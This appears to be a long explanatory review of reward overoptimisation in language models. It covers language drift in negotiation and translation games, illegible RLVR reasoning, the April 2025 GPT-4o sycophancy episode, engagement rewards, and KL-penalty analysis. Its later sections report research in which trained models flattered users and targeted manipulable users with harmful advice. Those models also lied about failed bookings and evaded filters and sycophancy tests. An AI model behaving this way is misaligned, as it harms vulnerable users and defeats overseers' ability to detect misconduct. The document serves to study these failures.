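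They examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test of the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring one they found 1 per cent of the time would move more than 13 nats from its reference model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. They couldn't search every sequence, but this is fair evidence that heavy tails didn't cause the declines seen in practice.

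Kwa and colleagues suspect that those declines occur because the errors depend on quality. In their example, quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of middling replies, those with quality between −1 and 1, have errors with a standard deviation of 2, while all other scores have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet among replies that score above 4, the middling ones outnumber the excellent ones by more than 500 to 1. Raising the required score never brings the average quality of the replies that reach it above 1. A reward model that scored bland encouragement erratically but excellent hints accurately would have this problem.

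BERTScore can't have heavy-tailed errors, because its value can't exceed 1. A reply that the policy writes once in 10,000 times can change the average score by at most 0.0002, so the policy can't gain much from rare, extreme errors. It can still raise its average score by repeating a small error in every conversation, as with the bland reply that suits all three teachers or the wrong fraction in familiar wording. METEOR and intent match can't exceed 1 either, yet GPT-2 overoptimised both on DailyDialog.

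## Drift in wording and meaning

A task reward can keep rising while a model stops using ordinary language, because the reward depends on what the listener does, not on how the message is worded. Suppose developers train a tutor and a simulated pupil together and reward both when the pupil gets a sum right. "Banana banana" would earn full reward if the pupil had learnt to respond to it by finding a common denominator. The tutor starts with English only because it learnt English first, and the reward does not favour English over this code.

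This kind of language drift can take three forms. Grammar can break down, so that "use twelfths" becomes "twelfths twelfths use". Wording can become less varied, as in the bland replies that BERTScore can favour. Words can also come to refer to something else, for instance if the tutor writes "halves" and the pupil has learnt to work in twelfths. A separate language model can detect broken grammar, because it gives such text a low probability, and word counts can detect reduced variety. A change in meaning is harder to detect because every sentence may still be correct English.

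### Negotiators trained against each other

For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided up some books, hats and balls. The items had different values for each person, neither could see the other's values, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a small recurrent network to imitate these people, then used REINFORCE to raise its score in negotiations with a second copy of itself. When both copies were updated, their messages diverged from human language, but the researchers did not measure how far.

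To prevent this drift, Lewis and colleagues froze the partner and made one imitation update after every four reward updates. A frozen partner can't learn a new code, so the model has to send messages the partner already understands. The language then changed only slightly. The model's perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86, and Lewis and colleagues point out that this may reflect different bargaining decisions instead of worse English.

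However, the model had learnt what worked on its partner. It averaged 7.1 out of 10 against the frozen network, compared with 5.4 for the imitation-trained model. Against people, it averaged only 4.3, compared with 4.7 for the imitation-trained model, because fewer of its negotiations ended in a deal (67.3 per cent, compared with 76.5 per cent).

Another version also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each message. Its messages were grammatical, but they often began with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, so these words no longer signaled acceptance. People found this frustrating. In the human negotiations, such phrases usually came at the end, and partners rarely continued bargaining after them. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model had learned this pattern and used it to get its offers accepted.

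### A translation game that measured the drift

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) designed a game in which every message had a known correct version. One network translated a French photo caption into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had already been trained on ordinary translations. The first network's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German caption, and the second network also kept learning during the game. The table gives BLEU scores for the English and German translations.

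| Training during the game | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second network only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, with the German reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with an added fluency reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with added fluency and image rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training with the German reward alone raised the German score by 8 points and lowered the English score by nearly 15. Most of the German improvement didn't require any drift, since training only the second network raised the German score by 6 points and left the English unchanged.

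The English changed in all three ways. One message about an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five times. The German network's translation still described an older man, but in a black shirt instead of a jacket. Across all the captions, the ratio of distinct words to total words fell from 0.87 to 0.65. In one run, the first network used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions that should have contained "child". No training text linked the two words, yet the German network translated "punk" as "Kind", the German for "child".

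Lee and colleagues tried to prevent this with two additions to the reward. The first was the log-probability of the English message according to a separate language model. This improved the grammar but narrowed the vocabulary, from 2,867 distinct words before the game to 2,438. It also led the network to overuse quotation marks, which are common in the language model's training text but rare in captions. The second, grounding in images, scored how well the message matched the photo. With both additions, the researchers no longer found swaps like "punk" for "child", and the German was also better than without them. They suggest that the additions restrict the two networks to a more stable range of possible languages. But grounding needs a picture for every message, and some messages, such as a hint about common denominators, have no obvious picture.

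A fluency reward can also cause drift if it is the only thing training maximises. In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write text that a frozen language model found as likely as possible. The text reached an average log-probability of −0.19 per token (a probability of about 0.83), higher than that of human text, but it was repetitive and unnatural. When they instead rewarded the same model for positive film reviews, without a KL penalty, it came close to the maximum reward, but another language model rated the reviews' naturalness near zero. The drift seen in the small networks can therefore also occur in larger models.

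### When people and the trained listener disagree

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested messages on human listeners. In their game, a speaker network described one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener network had to pick the scene described. Both networks learnt together and were rewarded for a correct choice. The table shows how often each listener chose correctly when the two scenes were similar, where guessing would be right half the time.

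| Speaker | Trained listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated human captions, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Reward only, no English | 98% | 50% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Reward chose among 20 captions from a frozen model | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that had never learnt English did best with its trained listener, but its messages were useless to people. The speaker that was first trained on captioning also became less useful to people after reward training. Without a KL penalty, one of its messages was little more than "camping" repeated.

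The last speaker in the table kept its language because training changed only which of 20 captions it picked, not the model that wrote them. This works if at least one caption suits the situation, and Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to work poorly with a general language model whose samples may all be unsuitable. Even when a speaker only chooses among captions, its words can come to refer to different things. A similar speaker sometimes used "tree" for the ground, and described a tent as being in the tree.

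To rule out faults in the language, they then let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the correct scene. When training adjusted only the choice of caption, the trained listener was right 88 per cent of the time and people 92 per cent. When training also adjusted how both networks processed the images, the trained listener improved to 96 per cent and people fell to 88. If each human figure rests on 400 judgements, as in the main experiment, the four-point fall could be due to chance, but the eight-point gap between the trained listener and people is less likely to be.

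In one case, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, yet the trained listener picked the right one. The sentence had evidently gained an additional meaning between the two networks, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the image was darker. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift. People form private conventions too (a tutor and pupil might agree to call a twelfth "a slice"), but this one had formed between two networks, so a person had no way of knowing it. No check on the text alone could have found the problem, because a person had written every sentence and every sentence was true.

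### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used the translation game to test a remedy that needs no pictures. The method alternates between training a teacher and training a student. The teacher starts as a copy of the student and trains briefly on the task. It then translates many French captions into English, and the student learns to reproduce these translations by supervised fine-tuning. The next teacher starts as a copy of the updated student. Keeping the imitation phase short tends to remove the teacher's odd usages, because a student with little training picks up regular patterns more easily than odd ones.

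Ordinary task training raised the German score by 11.3 BLEU points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level, though it didn't eliminate drift in rare words. When Lu and colleagues stopped the imitation phases partway through and continued with task training alone, the English began to deteriorate immediately.

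They also compared seeded iterated learning with mixing human translations into every update. When the human translations had enough weight to stop the drift, the German score was 0.9 to 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning. A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), combined the two methods because each had a weakness. Mixing in human text could collapse late in training, while seeded iterated learning produced models that gave human text a lower probability.

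### Drift in reasoning text

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a correct final answer however the reasoning is written. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) argues that this gives the reasoning text the same freedom that the networks' messages had in the language games.

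They define drift as a distance from human language. Write H for the probabilities with which people would produce each combination of reasoning and answer for a prompt x:

drift(π) = average over prompts of KL( H(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

Nobody can calculate H, but the theorems assume only that it exists. Because the order of the two distributions matters, this measure is large when the policy rarely produces text that people would write, whereas the usual KL penalty is large when the policy produces text that the reference model rarely would.

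The first theorem is that training on correct answers puts no upper limit on drift. The proof mixes the starting model with an imaginary one. The imaginary model always writes the reasoning that people would be least likely to write, then gives the most likely correct answer. As its share of the mixture grows, the reward never falls and the drift grows without limit.

According to the second, supervised fine-tuning does have a limit. If a model fits a fixed set of examples at least as well as it did at the start, it can't give any of the text in them a vanishingly small probability. The limit depends on the starting model and the examples, and it may be high.

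The third says that any cap on drift also limits the reward, because raising the cap would always allow a slightly higher reward. The highest possible reward comes from always giving the most likely correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, so a model that never gives those answers is infinitely far from people by this measure.

### What the theorems leave open

Sullivan and Koller note that their first theorem shows only that training permits unlimited drift, not that training produces it. They accept that a supervised model may in practice drift further than a reward-trained one, and they cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

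A more basic problem is that their measure also grows when a model becomes more reliable than people. Suppose 90 per cent of people answer 5/6 to the pupil's sum and 10 per cent wrongly answer 3/7. A model that gives the wrong answer once in 10,000 times has a drift of 0.60 nats, and one that gives it once in a million times has a drift of 1.06. The drift would grow without limit as errors became rarer, even if every word remained plain English. Yet a model that wrote gibberish half the time and perfectly human text the other half would have a drift of only 0.69 nats. The size of the drift alone therefore does not show whether the text is readable.

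The same example shows that the third theorem may matter little in practice. If drift were capped at 0.60 nats, the model would lose one correct answer in 10,000. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they don't establish how steep the trade-off is. It would be steeper on a problem that people almost always get wrong. They argue that to solve such a problem with human-like reasoning, a model would have to give a right answer after wrong reasoning, so the words would have changed their meaning. But the model could also write correct reasoning in plain English more often than people do. That is also drift by their measure, because H reflects how well people solve problems as well as how they write.

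### Familiar and novel tasks

Since the theorems don't predict when drift will happen, Sullivan and Koller propose that it happens when a task is new to the model. Training only has to make existing solutions more likely if the model can already solve the problems. Otherwise it has to produce new behaviour, which may come with new ways of writing.

They tested this on school mathematics problems with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model five times on human-written solutions and five times with a version of GRPO that rewarded correct answers. To measure legibility, they cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points and had three other small models guess, without seeing the problem, the answer it was leading to. A guess counted as right if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

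The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved and the difference in legibility. A negative difference means reward-trained reasoning was harder to follow than supervised reasoning. In the figures before training, a problem counts as solved if the first or last answer was correct, because the untrained models kept generating new problems after answering.

| Model | Before training | Supervised | Reward-trained | Legibility difference | Difference at similar accuracy |
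|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 32% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 3% | 24% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 61% | 63% | 79% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The task was largely familiar to Qwen, whose reasoning stayed as legible after reward training as after supervised training. Reward training made reasoning harder to follow in Llama and Gemma, for which the task was mostly new. Their reward-trained runs also predicted each other's answers less accurately than their supervised runs did, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. If so, a model can't be relied on to interpret another's reasoning, even when both had the same training.

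This is decent evidence that reward training can make reasoning less legible than imitation does, since the gap remained when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. The evidence about novelty is weaker. All three models worked on the same problems, so comparing familiar with novel tasks meant comparing Qwen with two other models that differ from it in many ways. Training one model on both familiar and novel problems would be a better test. The experiments also did not test the third theorem.

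The legibility test may also detect more than drift. In the published samples, the reward-trained Llama often writes stiff but understandable English and uses a whole sentence to restate a number from the problem. Slower reasoning gives a reader less information at each cut-off point, even if its words have their usual meanings. In one sample, the model writes that "the cost of the dog is $100" when the $100 is the price of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller treat this as a change of reference, but it could be an ordinary mistake by a small model. The evidence that "punk" had changed meaning was stronger, because that network repeatedly used the word for "child" and its partner understood it.

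### Mixed languages, and the replies people read

DeepSeek encountered drift in a much larger model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its R1-Zero model learnt to reason with rewards only for correct answers and the right format, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

consistency = words in the target language / all words

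If English is the target language and 180 of 200 words are in English, the score is 0.9. DeepSeek reports that rewarding this score caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance" but kept the reward because people found the reasoning more readable.

Sullivan and Koller consider this consistent with their third theorem, though they doubt that mixing languages is always drift, since bilingual people do it too. This is only weak support for the theorem. In the translation game, keeping the English closer to normal improved the German, so such constraints don't always reduce performance. The consistency score also checks only which language a word belongs to, so "punk" would count as English whatever the model used it to mean.

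Other models' reasoning has drifted further. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage from tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes the unexplained line "Ear illusions." They also cite Jose (2025), who found that leading models sometimes include illegible passages in otherwise valid reasoning. Removing these passages considerably reduced performance, so the models were apparently using them.

The evidence they give about replies to users is anecdotal. They cite an online tool that translates the style of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English, turning "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". They also mention instructions that users have written to make models use a simplified form of technical English. These examples show that some users find the style hard to read, but not how common this problem is or whether reward training caused the style. The sentence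 about merging is compressed jargon, which a model could also have learnt from programmers, and it is much easier to understand than the GPT-5 passage.

Replies may drift less than reasoning because preference training scores them. The theorems apply to text that the reward ignores, and Sullivan and Koller exclude reward hacking from their analysis. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, for example, the reward model scored only the final part of the output, not the reasoning before it. An unreadable reply would therefore probably have lost reward, while unreadable reasoning would not. A tutor rewarded only for a simulated pupil's success lacks this protection, because its replies can take any form that the pupil responds to.

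## Drift in conduct: flattery, engagement and manipulation

A flattering reply can be clear, grammatical and use words in their usual senses, so checks on a model's language won't detect anything wrong. The drift is in the model's conduct, meaning what it praises, leaves out or encourages. This is a particular risk when the reward comes from the user's reaction, because training then favours whatever produces that reaction, whether or not it helps the user.

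Suppose a pupil is proud of the wrong answer 3/7 and can give each of the tutor's replies a thumbs-up, which counts as a reward of 1. The pupil gives a thumbs-up to "Brilliant, you've got the hang of this!" 90 per cent of the time, and to a question that exposes the mistake 60 per cent of the time. If the reference model praises the wrong answer in 5 per cent of cases and asks the question in the rest, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 praises it in 51 per cent of cases.

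### Chatbots that became cheerful

An early example comes from Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They put more than 40 chatbots, built from small recurrent networks, on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies. They then trained new bots offline, using only this fixed collection and no new conversations. They used Q-learning, which predicts how much reward will follow each possible next token and favours tokens with high predictions. The reward was a weighted sum of seven signals.

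| Signal | Weight | What the program measured |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.157 | Half a point for a question word in the bot's reply, half for a question mark |
| Laughter | 0.153 | How often "ha" appeared in the user's response |
| Words elicited | 0.148 | Number of words in the user's response |
| Sentiment | 0.142 | How positive the user's response was, according to a network trained to predict emojis |
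| Change in sentiment | 0.142 | Whether the most positive moment came after the most negative one |
| Similarity | 0.138 | How close the bot's reply was in meaning to the user's message |
| Conversation length | 0.120 | Number of turns, with more credit for later replies |

A bot can earn the reward for questions without any help from the user, as the bots trained without a KL penalty did. They asked a question in every reply and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, which produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?"

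The bots trained with a KL penalty wrote plausible English, but they became more polite, cheerful and supportive. One answered "hey, what's up?" by saying it was happy that the user was not alone. None of the seven signals measured politeness or cheerfulness in the bot's own words. Jaques and colleagues noticed the change only after training, then listed phrases such as "nice to hear" and "you'll be fine" to measure it. They presume that such language drew positive responses in the collected conversations.

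The same thing happened when bots were rewarded for a single signal. The bot rewarded only for users' laughter became the most supportive and cheerful, and the one rewarded only for long user responses became very polite. But the polite bot wasn't the best at getting long responses from new users, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to the small dataset. A policy can evidently learn a manner that accompanied a reaction in its training data, even if that manner doesn't reliably produce the reaction.

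Ninety paid raters talked to the bots and scored them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The best total was 14.67 out of 35 with the KL penalty and 11.91 without it, which is good evidence for the penalty. But according to a footnote, the trained bots drew better reactions than the starting model without getting better quality ratings. The follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), lists the same ratings in an appendix. It also gives the starting model's total, which was 18.59, so the raters liked the bots considerably less after reward training.

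For the follow-up's main experiment, the researchers chose the signals more carefully. They compared about 30 candidates with users' upvotes and downvotes on individual replies, and kept eight that matched. They left out conversation length because it was no greater for upvoted replies. Similarity to the user's message and avoiding repetition made up 60 per cent of the new reward, and questions, laughter and positive sentiment made up the rest. The dataset was three times as large. Eighty new raters gave these results, with users' reactions measured in standard deviations from the average.

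| Model | Total rating | Diversity | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.03 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning, no KL penalty | 8.70 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning, KL penalty | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| Softer variant, KL penalty | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.25 |

The softer variant predicts future reward using all possible next tokens, instead of only the most promising one. It drew the most positive sentiment and laughter from users, but its rating was almost five points below the starting model's.

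The largest fall was in diversity, and the trained bots repeated themselves more, even though 30 per cent of the reward was for avoiding repetition. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the bots had narrowed their conversation to a few topics that had earned high rewards in the data. The raters may therefore have disliked the repetition more than the cheerfulness. Either way, users' immediate reactions were a poor guide to what the raters thought of the whole conversation.

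### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, a change of this kind reached a much larger audience when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. Users soon complained of sycophancy, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through replies that are too flattering or agreeable. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

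OpenAI explained itself in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals, covering correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, among other things. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

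A small change in the signals' weights can change which reply earns the higher reward. Suppose the primary signal scores the tutor's question about the pupil's mistake at 0.8 and the praise at 0.4, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.3 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the question scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.50. At 50 per cent, the praise scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.55. The order reverses at 60 per cent, although each signal's scores stay the same.

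OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Tests of the combined model missed the problem. Automated tests of chat and personality generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In small trials, users seemed to like the new model. Those trials relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of reaction that training had rewarded, so a model that had learnt to win approval would do well in them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though their main concern was its tone and style. The company released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

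Afterwards, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to treat personality and honesty problems as reasons to block a release. It also said it would block a release based on testers' judgement, even when the numbers looked good.

Outsiders could confirm the behaviour but not its cause. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT replied with "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". OpenAI is the only source for the weights of the reward signals, the test results and the testers' warnings, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. Neither of its posts gives results for the same update trained without the thumbs signal, which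 would directly test whether that signal mattered.

The posts also differ slightly on thumbs ratings, which the first describes as part of how OpenAI usually teaches its models and the second calls an additional signal in this update. Both could be true if the company had previously used the ratings in another way. The commentary *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who understood this to be the first time OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs data and thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

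Language models still flatter users. On his blog, Simon Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026 for its own model, Claude. An automatic classifier assessed whether Claude, when asked for personal guidance, was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It classified 9 per cent of these conversations as sycophantic, but 38 per cent of those about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships.

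These figures depend on how well the classifier recognises flattery, which is hard to judge when a question has no agreed answer. They also don't show how much of the flattery was caused by reward training. Reporting them by topic is still useful, because a single average would have hidden the two areas where the problem was worst.

### When people come back for more

Some developers reward engagement on purpose. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments on the app of Chai Research, where most of the researchers worked. The app's chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers trained small reward models, each to predict that the conversation would continue after a reply, that the user wouldn't ask the bot for a different reply, or both. The app then sent whichever of four candidate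 replies scored highest.

They gave each version to a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared the results with those of a chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies users had rewritten | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User keeps the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
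| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations most improved retention, the share of users who kept returning, the least. This fits the 2020 finding by Jaques and colleagues that conversation length didn't distinguish the replies users liked. It is less clear why retention differed. Users in all three groups asked for a different reply about 8 per cent less often, so a fall in rejected replies alone can't explain the difference.

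Retention arguably reflects real value. Users of an entertainment app come for enjoyment, nobody makes them return, and a month gives them time to tire of empty compliments. Retention is also closer than a thumbs-up to the long-term satisfaction that OpenAI later promised to weight more heavily.

But Irvine and colleagues assume that people who return are enjoying themselves, and they report no measure of whether users were better off. A lonely person might return every day to a chatbot that agrees with everything they say. The assumption is weaker still for a tutor or counsellor, whose success can end the need for further conversations. A reward based on retention would give a tutor a low score if a pupil mastered fractions in a week and left.

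Irvine and colleagues' method also limited how far the chatbot could drift. Choosing the best of four replies can make any reply at most four times as likely as before, so one that the model wrote 1 per cent of the time can appear at most 4 per cent of the time. They describe this as a first step towards training with PPO, which has no such limit. Their results show that an engagement reward can bring users back, but they don't show what a policy would learn from long training on that reward.

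### Learning which users to manipulate

A simulation can explore that question without putting anyone at risk. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already had safety training, to get good ratings from simulated users, which scored each reply from 1 to 10. The conversations were of four kinds:

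- People with problems such as gambling or drinking talked to a therapy chatbot.
- People asked an assistant to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always failed.
- People asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking.
- People asked about politics in a way that revealed their own opinions.

In each round, the researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which resembles DPO but learns from single replies labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. They did not test PPO, but they argue that the flawed feedback, not the algorithm, caused the results. A simpler method that only imitated the best conversations gave similar results more slowly.

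When every user rewarded harmful replies, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged people to drink, steal or gamble. The booking assistant told users it had made bookings when it hadn't, since they couldn't see the tool's error message. The advice chatbot left out the dangers of what people were considering, and the political one agreed with even the most extreme views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in similar ways.

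Real users of a therapy chatbot wouldn't all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues made only some of them manipulable. Even when these were just 2 per cent of users, the model learnt to encourage their harmful behaviour while continuing to treat everyone else appropriately. The reward explains why a small share is enough. If the model can tell the types of user apart, its average reward is

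average reward = Σ share of users of type u × average rating from users of type u

The model can raise its reward from each group separately, so flattering one group doesn't reduce its reward from the others. A smaller group contributes fewer examples and less reward, but its size doesn't change which replies earn the most from that group.

In the 2 per cent experiment, the model could tell users apart because each conversation began with notes about the user. For manipulable users, these included a trait such as being easily convinced by the therapist. The notes arguably made the distinction too obvious, so the researchers also tried subtler clues, this time with manipulable users making up half of the total. In one test, the notes differed only in that manipulable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learnt the harmful behaviour faster than with the original notes, perhaps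 because the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful.

In another test, both types of user began with identical messages and no notes, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with manipulable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

Weak clues like these would probably be less useful if manipulable users were rare. If a harmful reply gains as much reward from a manipulable user as it loses with anyone else, it raises expected reward only when the user is more likely than not to be manipulable. A clue only slightly more common among manipulable users is enough if they make up half of all users, but if they make up 2 per cent, the clue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the figures of 75 and 20 per cent to depend on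 the mix of users. Their evidence is therefore strong that a model can target a small minority it can easily recognise, but weaker that it can find such a minority through conversation alone.

The simulation was also unrealistic in ways that made harm more rewarding. Its booking tools always failed, and simulated users who took harmful advice always had a good experience afterwards. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that preference training could lead models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct. Paid evaluators are harder to target individually because the model usually has no information about them, whereas a chatbot with a memory may have a lot of information about its user.

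### Whether the behaviour spreads

A model that learns to exploit one reward might also behave badly in situations it was not trained on. Williams and colleagues tested each trained model in kinds of conversation that its training had not included. Harmful behaviour carried over easily to new topics within the same kind of conversation, and sometimes to a different kind. For example, the model trained to give advice about risky activities consistently lied to users about bookings, although it had not been trained to make them. The researchers connect this with Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2024), who found that reward hacking learnt in some tasks carried over to others.

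This is evidence that the behavior spreads between similar situations. In all four situations, the model could get a better rating by telling users what they wanted to hear, so a general habit of pleasing people would explain the result. The experiment does not show that flattery leads to unrelated misconduct, such as sabotaging a user's work when nobody is there to please.

The trained models' reasoning also changed, although training had not included any reasoning. When Williams and colleagues asked a therapy model to write out its reasoning before replying, the text almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. When they asked the model directly whether recommending drugs was ever excusable, it answered no. The researchers had to use an extreme prompt to get detailed reasoning, and they describe examples instead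 of counting them. The results are therefore weak evidence about why the model acted as it did, but better evidence that asking a model about its principles may not reveal how it treats particular users.

### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when this data made up 75 per cent of the total. The model probably learned how to respond to the requests in the safety data, while users' ratings continued to reward harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations.

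They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, written principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the obvious harm, but the model still learnt harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that passed.

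With bookings, the filter led the model to stop claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users then had no reason to complain about an error. The researchers had instructed the filter that users couldn't see the tool's messages and that hiding an error was deceptive, but it still missed much of this behaviour. Travellers discover a false booking when they reach the airport, but those who decide not to travel may never find out that the tool had failed.

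Standard tests also often failed to detect the harm. Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and many of the harmful models scored about the same as before training. The therapy model that had learnt to target 2 per cent of users showed no difference, because the tests didn't contain the notes that triggered its behaviour. A change confined to so few conversations can also leave the average KL divergence small. Adding safety data improved the scores of therapy models without making their advice to manipulable users much safer, so the tests would have given the developer false confidence.

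Language-model judges did better when they read conversations like those in training. They recognised open encouragement of gambling or violence but often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice conversations. Only the developer can easily run this kind of check, since outside testers don't know which users and topics the training covered.

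## Limiting drift during training and checking for it

Developers need to limit drift while they train a model and check for any that remains afterwards, because each method of limiting drift relies on an assumption about where the reward goes wrong. Most start with the KL penalty, whose effect depends heavily on its weight and the choice of reference model.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

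For a single prompt, training with the penalty maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × Σ π(y) × ln [ π(y) / ρ(y) ]

where the sums run over all possible replies y. To find the maximum, multiply each reference probability by e^(r/β), then divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

π*(y) = ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln [π*(y)/ρ(y)] + β ln Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the first formula cancels ρ and leaves

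J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the best policy. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) give the same solution in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. They caution that this solution assumes the policy can be any probability distribution, whereas a real network can produce only those its parameters allow, so training may end at a different policy.

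Z cancels when we compare two replies, a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ ρ(a) / ρ(b) ] × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Suppose a bland reply scores 0.05 more on BERTScore than a specific question, and the reference model finds them equally likely. With the penalty weight β at 0.05, training can multiply the odds of the bland reply over the question by e, or about 2.7, which gives the bland reply 73 per cent of their combined probability. With β at 0.01, the odds can grow by a factor of 148, which leaves the question with less than 1 per cent.

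Rescaling the scores also changes these odds. Rescaling BERTScore with a baseline of 0.7 makes every difference 3.3 times as large, which has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight β by 3.3. A weight of 0.05 then acts like 0.015, and the bland reply's odds grow by a factor of 28 instead of 2.7. GRPO also rescales scores when it divides by each group's standard deviation. If a group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, the penalty has roughly a hundredth of its nominal weight relative to the original scores. A weight copied from another experiment is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of that experiment's rewards.

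### Film reviews with and without the penalty

Ramamurthy and colleagues showed in 2022 what happens when the weight is zero. They repeated their film-review training of GPT-2 without a KL penalty.

| Training | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Supervised | 0.539 | 35.5 |
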